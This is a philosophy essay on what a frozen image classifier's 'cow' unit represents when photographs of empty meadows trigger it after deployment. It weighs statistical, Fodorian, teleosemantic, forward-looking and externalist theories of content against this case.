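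The state test makes it possible for R to represent neither cows nor grass after the shift. Suppose the network has another unit, Q, that is active for 80% of photographs with grass and 10% of those without. In training, R passes both tests for cow, because the probability of a cow is 0.93 given R and 0.81 given Q. In deployment, R fails the object test for cow. It also fails the state test for grass, because the probability of grass is 0.37 given R and 0.67 given Q, so by Usher's conditions it represents neither. This differs from content that was never settled between the two, since R did represent cows before the shift. Removing Q could make R represent grass, even with R itself unchanged.

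Allowing more candidate contents creates further problems for both measures. R is active for 98% of photographs of cows on grass, so "cow on grass" beats both cow and grass on the object test in training and in deployment. If "cow on grass" is an eligible content, the test implies that R had that content all along. The object test tends to favour narrow candidates, because any class has members that trigger a state especially well. Measured by average mutual information, "cow or grass" scores 0.68 bits in training and 0.35 in deployment, higher than cow both times, so the disjunction problem returns.

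Rupert's restriction to natural kinds would exclude "cow or grass" and probably "cow on grass". But he considers allowing combinations of natural kinds, to explain how a male chimpanzee could have a basic term for females in heat, and he worries that this would let in too many kinds. Eliasmith prefers simple candidates that other sciences also recognize, but he accepts some contents that we would describe with "or". On his view, someone who cannot tell dogs from cats has a single category that covers both. When she applies it to a cat, she is mistaken by the standard of people who can tell them apart, but not by her own. If the network has no other way to separate cows from grass, he could likewise say that an empty meadow falls within R's category, though the people who labelled the photographs would call the response a mistake.

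### Which photographs count?

If only the base rate changes, so that cows become rarer but look the same and appear on grass as often, the forward probability P(R | cow) stays the same and the backward probability P(cow | R) falls. With the training figures, reducing the share of cows from 50% to 10% leaves P(R | cow) at 0.942 but lowers P(cow | R) from 0.93 to 0.61. Both kinds of mutual information can change too, because they depend on how often R is active overall.

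A theory based on forward probabilities is unaffected by changes in base rates if the candidates never occur together, but cows and grass often do. Suppose that cows make up 60% of the training photographs instead of 50%, and that everything else stays the same. More of the photographs of grass now show a cow, so P(R | grass) rises to 0.947, while P(R | cow) is still 0.942. Under the object test, the added photographs of cows change what R meant during training from "cow" to "grass".

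One response is to calculate the probabilities over a broader range of conditions than the photographs the network is given, as Eliasmith's phrase "all stimulus conditions" suggests. Pastures, beaches and barns were all possible conditions from the beginning, so moving the network from one to another should not affect its content. But a probability still requires weighting the conditions. Eliasmith suggests that conditions differ in physical variables such as distance and lighting, and that changing these should leave the object unchanged. The grass around a cow is a condition if we hypothesize that R represents cows, but it is the object, and the cow a condition, if we hypothesize that R represents grass. So we can't decide what to hold fixed without already treating the cow or the grass as the object.

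Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, proposes a neutral context, in which circumstances that favour one candidate balance those that favour the other. For R, this could be a set of photographs in which the four combinations of cow and grass are equally common. P(R | cow) is then 0.79, which is higher than P(R | grass) at 0.74, and neither figure depends on where anyone uses the network. On this version of the theory, R's content is therefore "cow" both before and after the shift, and its responses to empty meadows are errors. This also fits the fact that R's four response rates have not changed.

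The balanced set does not solve every problem, since "cow on grass" still has a forward probability of 0.98. The set is also neutral only between the candidates someone thought to balance. Suppose most of its cows stand near a fence, and fences help to activate R. The fences then raise the forward probability for cow, just as cows raised it for grass. A set that also balanced fences could give a different answer.

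Usher thinks that content can change when a system's responses change. He discusses experiments in which Freedman and colleagues (2001) trained monkeys to sort pictures of cats and dogs, and then to sort the animals by a different feature. As he describes the results, some neurons that had responded to cats came to respond to animals with long legs. He says that these neurons now represent long-legged animals, whatever they represented before. The case does not support re-pointing in a frozen network, because retraining changed the neurons' responses and nothing comparable has happened to R.

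Rupert's theory could allow content to move with the statistics, because success rates are cumulative. Suppose the finished network processes 10,000 photographs with the training statistics and then deployment photographs. If every photograph activates some representation, the success rates for R are the forward probabilities over everything the network has processed so far. Cow starts with the higher success rate, and grass overtakes it after about 570 deployment photographs. Rupert requires a kind to lead by a statistically significant margin, so around this point R would refer to neither kind.

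A running total determines when the reference changes, but that point depends on how many photographs the total already includes. If the network had first processed 100,000 photographs with the training statistics, grass would not have overtaken cow until about 5,700 photographs into deployment. Two networks with identical weights, processing the same beach photographs, could therefore refer to different things because one had previously processed more photographs of pastures.

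Isaac notes that the mathematical theory of information assumes a single stable joint distribution of events. A distribution shift violates this assumption, so there may be no single value for how much information R carries about cows. He argues that such violations suggest a new way to explain misrepresentation. A theorist could, for example, keep the training distribution as the standard and say that R misleads the network when the actual distribution differs from it. This would allow for error, but R's content can then depend on the proportion of cows in the training set.

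### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián argue that statistical theories do not allow enough error. Their example is the dronefly, a harmless insect that avoids being eaten because it looks like a honeybee. A predator that sees either insect enters the same brain state, which causes it to leave the insect alone. Intuitively, the state represents bees, and the predator is mistaken when a dronefly triggers it.

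Suppose that a bee and a dronefly each trigger the state with a probability of 0.6, and that 40% of these insects are bees and 60% are droneflies. By Bayes' theorem, the backward probabilities are proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for bees and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for droneflies. If nothing else triggers the state, droneflies cause 60% of its occurrences, so it misrepresents more often than not. The object test cannot yield this result, because it requires bees to be more likely than droneflies to trigger the state, and here the two are equally likely to do so.

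Mimics such as droneflies could even become more likely than bees to trigger the state. When most insects that look like bees are harmless, predators may do well to attack them anyway. Real bees would then benefit from looking less like the insects that predators attack, and could evolve in that direction. Artiga and Sebastián think the state could represent bees even then.

They also object that content should not depend on how common things are, because one could then change what a frog's mental state is about by killing some bees. This is a serious objection to any theory that picks the object with the highest backward probability. On such a theory, if 60% of the insects were bees, the state would mean "bee". If enough bees died, it would come to mean "dronefly", even though the frog and the surviving insects had not changed.

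The objection does not work against the object test in this example. Killing bees does not change the probability that a surviving bee triggers the state, so bees and droneflies remain tied however many bees die. The objection does apply to R, where adding cows changed the verdict from cow to grass. The number of cows can affect the forward probability for grass because a photograph can show both a cow and grass, whereas an insect cannot be both a bee and a dronefly. Proxies usually occur together with their targets in training, so the objection is more serious for learned concepts than for mimicry.

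A defender could accept that the predator's state represents droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that Rupert seems willing to accept a similar result, but he is more cautious than that. He imagines females of one species whose term for suitable mates responds more reliably to males of another species. Mating with those males produces no offspring but does the females almost no harm, and they still mate with their own kind often enough to reproduce. On his theory, the term would refer to the other species' males. Rupert says the right answer is unclear, and asks anyone who thinks the term refers to males of the females' own species to argue for it.

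Artiga and Sebastián argue from behaviour. If the predator's state means "dronefly", it is a mystery why the predator refuses to eat a harmless insect whenever the state occurs. If it means "bee" or "dangerous animal", the refusal makes sense. Similarly, the females' behaviour and the existence of the mechanism that produces it would be hard to explain if the term did not refer to males of their own species.

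The argument rules out "dronefly" as the content, but it less clearly rules out contents that cover both insects. A predator that represents "bee-looking thing", and has learned to avoid such things because some of them sting, would behave the same way. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this is plausible only for predators with simple minds. People can think about bees as well as about things that look like bees, and could still do so if they usually applied their bee concept to droneflies. The suggestion also raises their separate objection that statistical theories select causes too close to the senses.

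Even if R meant "grass", we could explain why the network outputs "cow" when R is active. Grass was good evidence of a cow in the training photographs, and gradient descent adjusted the later weights accordingly. The corresponding argument for R is therefore even weaker, since it would depend on there being no such explanation.

On Eliasmith's (2005) theory, content depends both on statistics and on how later processes decode and transform a neural representation. His earlier work gives a reason to include later processes. A "dog" state leads the system to attribute properties, such as being vicious, that a dog can have and photons cannot. This helps explain why the state is about the dog and not the light reaching the eye. If later layers used R to predict where the animal's legs were, or whether it would moo, that would be a reason to say that R represents cows. An image classifier that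 only adds R's activation to the score for "cow" provides much less evidence of this kind, since it could use a grass detector in the same way.

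## Do theories based on laws or functions keep content stable?

On the statistical theories, adding photographs of cows to the training set can change what the cow unit, R, is about, even if R responds to each kind of photograph exactly as before. On Fodor's theory, content depends on how some causal laws depend on others, and it does not matter how often anything triggers the state. On teleosemantic theories, content depends on what evolution or training shaped the state to do. A frozen network's connections and training history do not change when it processes new photographs, so on both approaches R should keep whatever content it had, which may still be "grass". In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) bases content on how a system would correct its own mistakes, so on his view it matters whether the network is still learning.

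### Errors that depend on correct uses

Fodor first published his theory, known as asymmetric dependence, in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics* and revised it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). According to the theory, a state's errors exist only because of its correct uses. In an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a cleverly painted mule triggers a person's "zebra" state, but only because zebras trigger that state. If zebras stopped triggering it, so would the mule, but if the person learned to spot the paint, zebras would still trigger it.

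The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three conditions. Applied to R, they imply that R means "cow" if:

1. It is a law that cows cause R to be active.
2. Anything else that causes R to be active does so only because cows do, and cows would still do so if the other thing did not.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link between cows and R now would break the other links now.

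This gives an answer to the disjunction problem. If dogs stopped triggering a "dog" state, the law that dogs or foxes trigger it would also fail. But if only foxes stopped triggering the state, that wider law would fail and the law about dogs would survive, so the law about dogs is the basic one. The theory also covers triggers that nobody would confuse with a dog. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make someone think of a dog, but only because dogs can trigger the same state.

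### Cutting the routes into R

Whether R meets the conditions depends on its connections. The version of R in the statistical examples responds to some cows without grass and some grass without cows. Suppose some of the units feeding into it respond to the outline of an animal and others to the texture of grass, and the two routes work separately. An experimenter can cut either route by setting its weights to zero. R still responds to half of the empty meadows when the outline route is cut, and to 60% of the cows on bare ground when the texture route is cut. R's link to cows and its link to grass do not depend on each other, so R does not meet the second condition for "cow" or for "grass".

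"Cow or grass" also fails Fodor's conditions. If grass stopped triggering R, it would no longer be a law that cows or grass trigger R, but cows still would, so the link between cows and R doesn't depend on the wider law. This doesn't show that R has no content, because Fodor offered his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary. His theory therefore leaves open whether R has content, which is the closest it comes to the reading on which R's content was never settled.

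The result depends on how the network is connected. In the original example, R did not respond to cows on sand, which suggests that it received input only about grass. If so, a cow could trigger R only by standing in a pasture, so the link between cows and R depended on the link between grass and R, and R meant "grass" all along. In a third possible network, only the outline units connect to R, and the texture units make the outline units easier to activate. Grass can then trigger R only through the route that cows use.

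| Connections into R | Does grass trigger R with the cow route cut? | Do cows trigger R with the grass route cut? | R's content on Fodor's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture only | Yes (there is no separate cow route) | No | Grass |
| Outline and texture, separately | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Outline only, with texture acting on the outline units | No | Yes | Cow |

The last two networks could have identical response rates for every kind of photograph. A statistical theorist would have to give their R units the same content, while on Fodor's theory only one of those units means "cow". To apply his theory, we have to intervene on the network.

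### A historical dependence

Grass triggers R only because cows stood on it in the training images. If the cows had stood on beaches, R would have come to respond to sand. A defender of the view that R means "cow" might appeal to this dependence, but it concerns how R came to respond to grass, and the third condition excludes facts about how a response arose.

Fodor required that the dependence hold at a single time, and he had a good reason. In Pavlov's experiments, food made a dog salivate, and later a bell did too. The bell probably had this effect only because food had it first, but salivation does not mean "food". By the time the engineers freeze R's weights, the grass route has its own weights. Deleting the outline route would not change them, just as making the dog indifferent to food would not instantly make it indifferent to the bell.

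Continued training doesn't meet the condition either. If the outline route disappeared from a network that was still learning, corrections might weaken the network's response to grass. But this would take many photographs, and the condition requires the grass link to fail immediately.

Fodor's theory does keep R's content stable. A frozen network's weights produce the same dependencies before and after the shift, so he has no reason to say that R changed from "cow" to "grass". Because content depends only on these dependencies, R means "cow" if grass affects it only because cows do, whatever the designers were trying to teach.

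### Pixels and artificial turf

Fodor himself discussed an objection that arises because cows affect R only through pixels. Suppose that a single pattern of pixels, P, carried the whole effect. If P stopped triggering R, cows would stop triggering it too. But if cows came to look different, they could stop triggering R while P still triggered it. The law linking P to R is therefore the basic one, so on his theory R would mean P.

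In reality, cows produce an enormous number of patterns. The Encyclopedia argues that this makes matters worse, because there may be no basic law. If one pattern stopped triggering R, cows would still trigger it through the others. If cows changed their appearance, all the old patterns would still trigger it. There is no single link on which all the others depend, so the conditions assign R no content.

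The objection also applies to the one network in which R seemed to mean "cow". We cut the cow route between the outline units and R, which also stopped grass from triggering R. If we had cut it earlier, so that the outline units no longer responded to cows, grass could still have triggered R through them. Whether R means "cow" therefore depends on where we cut the route, and Fodor's conditions include no rule for choosing the place.

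A related problem arises when a system cannot tell two things apart. People once used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that nobody could then distinguish. Anything that stopped jadeite from triggering a person's "jade" state would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. Because the dependence was symmetrical, the state could mean neither jadeite nor nephrite. The network can partly distinguish cows from grass, so this problem does not directly affect the choice between them. But if artificial turf looks the same as grass in photographs, even a unit that receives only texture information cannot mean "grass".

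Adams and Aizawa (1994) also objected that electrodes or drugs could presumably trigger almost any brain state. Such causes do not depend on dogs or cows. Researchers routinely do the equivalent in networks when they edit activations to see how the output changes. Overwriting R's value makes R active whether or not cows would activate it, so R fails the second condition. Fodor could count only causes that reach R through the network's input, but patterns of pixels would then be even stronger candidates for what R is about.

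Several critics also ask why foxes would trigger a "dog" state only because dogs do. The natural answer, that we associate foxes with dogs, already assumes that the state means "dog". A network's connections could explain the dependence without mentioning meaning, as they did where texture acted through the outline units. But in many ordinary mistakes, a fox presumably triggers the state through the same fur and leg detectors as a dog, so cutting those connections would end both responses. The dependence would then be symmetrical in the kind of case Fodor wanted to explain.

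### What training shaped R to do

The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure. The Encyclopedia points out that the same device could serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and that its function determines which of the two it measures. Teleosemantics extends this idea to internal states. Its supporters need functions that do not come from anyone's intentions, and natural selection seems to provide them. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs notice fewer of these rabbits, so the rabbits leave more offspring and the neurons spread. The neurons then have the function of registering dogs, and they fail to perform it when a bush makes them fire.

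A function of this kind persists when the surroundings change. If every dog left the area, the neurons would still exist because of past dogs. Selection may also provide the rule for choosing normal conditions that Stampe's theory lacked. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests combining the two ideas, so that a state represents a feature if being reliably caused by that feature helps to explain why selection favoured the organism. The conditions that matter for R would then be those in which its activity reduced the training loss. These included cows standing on the grass, which made the response useful, so an empty meadow would count as abnormal.

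This requires training to do for R what natural selection did for the rabbits, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* holds that it can. *The Vector Grounding Problem* relies less on the analogy between training and natural selection. It notes that on some prominent theories, including Nicholas Shea's (2018), a history of learning may be enough to give a state a function. If so, it doesn't matter whether gradient descent is a form of selection.

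Natural selection acts on random mutations, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards a lower loss. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* mentions this difference and sets it aside, because both processes still provide a goal. But natural selection also involves competition. Rabbits with the neurons lived alongside rabbits without them, so we can ask what gave one group the advantage. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network, so R was not selected over a better cow detector, which may never have existed.

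In another respect, training fits the theory better than evolution does. Fodor doubted that natural selection could act on details as fine as the firing of particular neurons. The brain is too changeable for that, he thought, and individuals differ too much. Gradient descent acts on every weight, and we can write down what it does. Suppose R's activation is φ(z), where z is the weighted sum of the activations gᵢ of the units that feed into it. For a photograph with loss L, the weight wᵢ changes by:

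Δwᵢ = −η × (∂L/∂R) × φ′(z) × gᵢ

Here η sets the step size, and φ′(z) is how strongly R reacts to a small change in its input. The term gᵢ depends on what is in the photograph, such as how much grass texture a unit has detected. The term ∂L/∂R is how a small increase in R's activity would change the loss, which depends on the label. For a photograph labeled "cow", more activity in R would usually reduce the loss, so ∂L/∂R is negative and the weight from any active unit increases.

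If every cow in the training set stood on grass and no other photograph showed grass, the outline and texture units were active together. For each photograph, training then changed both sets of weights in the same direction. If the texture units were more active at the start, their weights grew faster, so the texture route might still end up much stronger. Once R could predict the labels from grass, ∂L/∂R was close to zero and the outline weights grew little. This explains why R responds to grass, but it does not yet establish what R's function is, because each weight's value depends on both the texture in the photographs and the labels.

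### Selected for which?

Fodor argued that natural selection leaves this kind of question open. Rabbits that freeze at anything that looks like a dog will survive as well as rabbits that freeze at dogs, if the look-alikes they meet are mostly dogs. We could say that selection favoured sensitivity to dogs or to dog look-alikes, since the same neurons spread on either description. Similarly, in a training set where cows and grass always appeared together, responding to one lowered the loss as much as responding to the other. Anyone who accepts Fodor's argument therefore has a reason to think that R's content was never settled.

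Dretske's later theory, from his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, faces a similar difficulty. He distinguished the triggering cause of a behaviour, which makes it happen now, from its structuring cause, which explains why that trigger came to produce that behaviour. An animal's learning recruits an internal state to control a movement because the state indicates something useful, and the state then has the function of indicating it. For R, the triggering cause of the output "cow" may be an empty meadow, while the structuring cause is whatever R indicated in training that led gradient descent to connect R to that output.

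Buckner presents a dilemma about "indicates". If indication requires a perfect correlation during learning, the content may be definite, but the theory again rules out mistakes in that period. If a weaker correlation is enough, the state indicates many things at once. A state that makes a bird peck at a fly may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks. All of these also correlate with the reward, and reinforcement learning is sensitive only to such correlations. R likewise indicated cows, grass, pasture, and large animals, so Dretske needs something besides correlation to choose between them.

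Millikan (1991) and Neander (1995) replied to Fodor that only one of his candidates explains the rabbits' success. Freezing was useful because dogs eat rabbits, whereas things that merely look like dogs do not. This holds even if being a dog and looking like one coincided throughout the rabbits' history.

We can apply this reply to R by varying one factor at a time. More activity in R would reduce the loss on a photograph labelled "cow" even if it showed no grass, and would increase the loss on one labelled "no cow" even if it showed grass. So grass did not make R's activity useful, even if every training photograph showed both cows and grass or neither. This supports interpreting R as meaning "cow" and its response to an empty meadow as an error.

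The result holds even for a unit whose only input is about grass. It also bears on the worry that a unit that is usually wrong about cows can't be about them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* observes that prey animals may often represent a predator when none is there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack. If function fixes content, frequent errors do not change it, so R could respond only to empty meadows for a year and still be about cows.

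### A label or a score in place of a predator

However, the same test counts against "cow". Suppose 1,000 training photographs had the label "cow", but 30 of them showed bison that the labeller mistook for cows. More activity in R lowered the loss for all 1,000. If a photograph showed a cow but had the label "no cow", more activity raised the loss. Whether R's activity was useful depended on the label in every case, so the reply to Fodor seems to give R the content "thing with the label 'cow'".

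Nicholas Agar (1993) made a comparable objection about the rabbits. He argued that "dog" is not the best candidate for the property that explains their success. Freezing helped because the animal was a predator with certain characteristics, not because it was a dog. Looking for the best explanation rules out "dog look-alike" as the content, but it may also rule out "dog".

A defender of "cow" can point out that in 970 cases, the word "cow" was in the file because the labeller had seen a cow. The presence of cows therefore explains most of R's success by explaining the labels. But this answer depends on how far back along the causal chain the theorist chooses to look. A theorist who stops at the file gets "labelled 'cow'", while one who goes back to what the labeller saw gets "cow". Both results exclude "grass", since the grass did not cause the labels.

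*The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes two levels of function in language models that correspond roughly to these stopping points. A model's proximate function is to predict the next token. Its ultimate functions are what it is supposed to achieve by making these predictions, and they may concern the world. The paper argues that training with human feedback can give a model an ultimate function that does concern the world. People rank the model's answers by standards that often include truthfulness. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and then adjust the language model to earn a high predicted score. According to the paper, this gives the language model the function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one.

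The reply to Fodor causes more trouble here than it did for R. Suppose the people who rank the answers share a mistaken belief about cattle, so an answer that repeats the mistake gets a high score while a true one gets a low score. The false answer succeeds because of its score, which depends on the reward model, which depends on what those people believed. Truth matters only as far as it affected their beliefs. We could still say that the function is to give true answers and that the feedback was faulty, but we would again need a reason to look further back than the score. The same choice arises for an agent trained on points in a game.

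### Producing a response and making use of it

Supporters of teleosemantics also disagree about which part of a system has the relevant function. Neander later argued that a perceptual state represents the features that it has the function of responding to. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes her example of toads, which have states that fire in response to small, dark, moving objects. Selection favoured this response because it helped toads catch flies, but on her view the states represent small, dark, moving objects, because those are the features they have the function of responding to.

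This approach gives priority to gᵢ in the formula for gradient descent. Training strengthened R's response to grass, and that response is why R's activity reduced the loss. So R's function is to respond to grass, and it represented grass all along. An empty meadow triggers R correctly, and the mistake is in the later step to the label "cow". If both routes into R are strong, its function might be to respond to a combination of outline and texture, which is harder to put into words.

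On most versions of Millikan's theory, by contrast, content comes from the function of the systems that use a representation. The later layers of the classifier use R to choose a label, and in training they succeeded when a cow was there. This gives priority to ∂L/∂R and to the cows behind the labels. R therefore means "cow" and is often wrong after the shift.

Both approaches keep R's content stable, and the facts about the network are the same on both. Whether R is making mistakes about cows depends on whether its function is to produce the response that training strengthened or to serve the use that made that response worth strengthening. The toad example gives some support to Neander's view, because scientists who study the toad's visual system want to know what its cells respond to. But anyone explaining why the classifier exists would have to mention cows.

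Further training could give R a new function. If the engineers retrained the network to label pastures, and gradient descent preserved R because its response to grass helped with the new task, R would come to mean "grass" on either approach. The new training, not the change in the photographs, would cause this re-pointing.

### Looking forward to corrections

Buckner agrees with teleosemantics that a state's content can go beyond what the system can currently distinguish, but he looks for the standard of correctness in the system's own ability to detect and correct errors rather than in its past. In the kind of learning he has in mind, the system makes predictions, as networks that fill in hidden patches of images do, and changes its representations when those predictions fail.

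His definition concerns a representation N that currently indicates a cluster of features F in an environment E. N's forward-looking content is a property F+ such that properly functioning error-correction learning makes it systematically likely that any revisions to N will make N a better indicator of F+ in E. For R, F might be a mixture of grass texture and animal outlines. If the likely revisions would make R respond less to grass and more to cows, its forward-looking content is already "cow".

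Buckner's example is a person whose "duck" state responds to a plastic decoy. Her earlier experience leads her to expect quacking and feathers. When they fail to appear, she has evidence of a mistake, and she may rely more on quacking next time. She can make this revision without knowing where her revisions will eventually lead, which answers the charge that the theory is circular. The system corrects itself by measuring its errors against its current input, so it needs no access to F+. A revision can also be mistaken, in which case it tends to cause more errors and further revision.

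The theory accounts naturally for mistakes during learning, which were a problem for Dretske. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers any better than she could then, so her history gives no obvious reason to say that her state was about cats but not tigers. Buckner says that the state meant "cat" because children in her position reliably learn the difference. By the same reasoning, R could have meant "cow" in training without ever having had to distinguish a cow from the grass beneath it.

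To show how such revision could work, Buckner uses Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The model is a network that learns to predict the next state of its own input, and its middle layer has fewer units than its input layer. This limited space tends to make the network merge patterns that predict the same things, but it separates patterns that predict different things because it must predict accurately. As long as cows and grass always appear together, representing them separately would not improve its predictions. When one appears without the other, prediction errors push the network to distinguish them.

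### Frozen networks and continuing learners

A classifier with frozen weights cannot learn from its mistakes. Buckner contrasts people, who can, with frogs, which keep snapping at pellets that look like flies however often the pellets turn out to be inedible. He denies that the frog's state has forward-looking content, because no learning process is improving its ability to track flies. He allows that natural selection or basic associative learning may produce simpler kinds of content, which seem to suit states that respond inflexibly to appearances. A frozen R resembles the frog's state, since it would respond to empty meadows forever. If R has only this simpler kind of content, it most likely represents grass, or the way grass looks, and would have done so all along.

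Two features of Buckner's theory make it harder to apply to R. He ascribes contents to the whole agent, whereas R is one unit in a classifier. He also excludes supervised learning, for much the same reason that Fodor objected to relying on a teacher's intentions, so a classifier trained on labels would lack forward-looking content even while its weights were changing. The theory is easier to apply to a network that learns by predicting its own input, such as one that watches video from a farm.

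Suppose engineers train a network of this kind and then freeze it. The definition concerns how a representation would change if learning revised it at all, so one could argue that freezing makes no difference. The engineers could resume training, and the likely revisions would be the same. But Buckner denies ambitious contents to agents that are constitutionally incapable of improving, even when they meet strong evidence of error. If a frozen network counts as incapable, R could mean "cow" on Monday and something more modest on Tuesday because someone had stopped the training, although the network's weights and surroundings were the same. If it doesn't, the capacity for correction seems to belong partly to the engineers, and Buckner wanted it to belong to the system.

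Language models make the boundary less clear. *The Vector Grounding Problem* treats it as genuine learning when a large model picks up a new task from examples in a prompt, even though its weights stay fixed. A frozen model might therefore adjust to evidence of error during a conversation. However, this learning is lost when the conversation ends, and Buckner's definition requires revisions that steadily improve a representation, so temporary changes in how a model uses a state may not count.

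If the video network keeps learning after a shift, it can learn from its prediction errors. When R is active for an empty meadow, the network predicts legs and horns that never appear. As with corrected labels, learning from these errors might change R's response to grass or only how the network uses R. In principle, a researcher could find out which is more likely by continuing to train many copies of the network on videos in different orders. If R came to track cows in nearly all of them, it meant "cow" before the revisions began, and its responses to empty meadows were errors. If it nearly always came to track grass, it already meant "grass". If the copies divided evenly, neither revision would be systematically likely, which fits the reading that R's content was never settled. Buckner also mentions the possibility that a representation midway between two contents would split in two.

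Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) followed a similar strategy in an experiment on ravens. Ravens hide food, and they take more care when another raven can see them. Sceptics had argued that the birds respond only to visible signs of another bird's gaze and don't represent seeing. The experimenters first let ravens use a peephole to steal food that they had watched a person hide. The ravens then hid food themselves beside an open peephole, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. The ravens behaved as they did when another bird could see them, although there was no gaze to observe. Buckner concludes that "seeing" was the right content even before the ravens learned to use the peephole as a cue.

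The experiment shows that the ravens could transfer what they had learned to a situation without the usual cue, although Buckner acknowledges that some remain unconvinced. His further claim about what the ravens' states meant beforehand depends on his theory. Someone who thinks past responses fix content could say that the ravens had represented gaze and then learned something new. The same disagreement would arise over the copies of the video network, since their later behaviour shows what R tends to become.

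Buckner's definition also refers to the environment, so moving a network can change the content of its states before any of its weights change. On a dairy farm with some empty fields, the likely revisions might turn R into a better cow detector. On a golf course there are no cows, and the network could learn from its prediction errors only that R's activity is a poor sign of legs and horns. If revisions there would make R a better indicator of grass, its content changes from "cow" to "grass" as soon as the golf course becomes its environment. Buckner accepts that content can change when an unlikely series of revisions moves a representation from one stable property towards another, but here the content would change before the revisions took place.

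## Can reference change while the network stays the same?

On Buckner's definition, moving a learning network from a dairy farm to a golf course could change what the cow unit, R, is about before any of the network's weights change. His theory is a form of externalism, the view that what a word or an internal state refers to depends partly on its surroundings and history. Externalists deny that examining the network alone could show us what R refers to. But externalism doesn't imply that R's reference changes whenever its surroundings do. In the classic examples of reference changing over time, the people involved also acquire new memories, which a network with frozen weights cannot do.

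### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for externalism in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same as H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had the same experiences and beliefs about the liquid they each called "water". Putnam held that her word still referred to H₂O and her double's to XYZ. The two speakers were alike on the inside (if we ignore the water in their bodies), so the difference in reference must come from outside them.

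The outputs of two identical networks could also refer to different things. Suppose the animals in Twin Earth's pastures look just like cows but belong to an unrelated species. Engineers on the two planets could train networks on identical files of pixels and labels and end up with identical weights. By Putnam's reasoning, the output "cow" would refer to cows on Earth and to the other species on Twin Earth. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* concludes that, if externalism is correct, interpreting an AI system requires knowledge of its environment as well as its computations.

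This example compares two networks with different histories, so it doesn't show that a single network's reference can change. It also differs from the case of cows and grass because XYZ played no part in how the Earth speaker learned the word "water", whereas grass was in nearly every photograph from which R learned to respond to cows.

### Slow switching and drifting names

Tyler Burge discussed change over time in "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988). Suppose kidnappers move a sleeping woman from Earth to Twin Earth, and she never finds out. On her first morning she points at a glass of XYZ, says "that's water", and is wrong, because her word still refers to H₂O. But many externalists think that if she stays for years, drinking XYZ and talking about it with her new neighbours, her word will come to refer to XYZ. If she then said "that's water" about a glass of XYZ, she would be right,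 although she noticed no change.

Her repeated causal contact with XYZ could drive the switch, and so could her reliance on the speakers around her, whose word "water" already refers to XYZ. Burge required her to stay long enough to form the relations with her new surroundings that the new thoughts depend on, but he did not say how long that would take. Paul Boghossian argued in "Content and Self-Knowledge" (1989) that such switches threaten the idea that we know our own thoughts just by reflecting on them, since the traveller could not tell by reflection which liquid she was thinking about. Philosophers disagree about whether she loses her old concept, keeps it alongside the new one, or ends up with a single concept that covers both liquids.

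The reference of a name can also change. According to Saul Kripke's theory in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), someone gives a name to an object, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker, each of whom intends to use it as the previous one did. Gareth Evans had already raised a difficulty for this theory in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973). "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and applied the name to the island. He intended to use the name as they did, so on Kripke's theory it should still refer to part of the mainland, but it refers to the island. Kripke later suggested that the widespread intention to talk about the island had overridden the older link to the mainland.

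Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, retell his example of a young man nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers take him for Turnip. At first, most of what they associate with the name comes from the man who left. As they see more of the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source and the name comes to refer to him. Dominance depends on how significant the information is as well as how much there is, so the reference need not change at the point where the newcomer has supplied just over half of the information.

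In both examples, something inside the speakers changes. The traveller stores memories that XYZ caused, and the villagers store facts about the newcomer. After 10,000 empty meadows, R in a frozen classifier still has the same weights, and it contains no stored information whose main source could have changed from cows to grass. The examples therefore support re-pointing for a network that keeps learning, or for a system that keeps written notes and consults them later. To extend them to a frozen classifier, the externalist has to find something that changes outside the network, such as a running count of R's causes, as on Rupert's theory, or the habits of the network's users.

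### Reference that is undecided

If a switch takes years, it is unclear what the traveller's word refers to halfway through. Hartry Field's "Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference" (1973) offers a way to describe such cases, using Newton's word "mass" as its example. Modern physics distinguishes a quantity that is the same for all observers (rest mass) from one that increases with speed (relativistic mass). Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. He also believed that an object's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true of rest mass. Nothing in his use of the word favoured one quantity over the other, so Field says it partially referred to each. A sentence containing it is true if true on both interpretations, false if false on both, and otherwise neither.

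This makes precise the reading on which R's content was never settled. Suppose R partially refers to cows and partially to grass, and has the response rates from the statistical examples. Its activation is correct on both interpretations if the photograph shows a cow and grass, and mistaken on both if it shows neither. If the photograph shows only one of them, there is no fact about whether the activation is correct.

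| R's activation is | Share of activations in training | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on both interpretations | 87% | 25% |
| Correct on only one | 11% | 73% |
| Mistaken on both | 2% | 2% |

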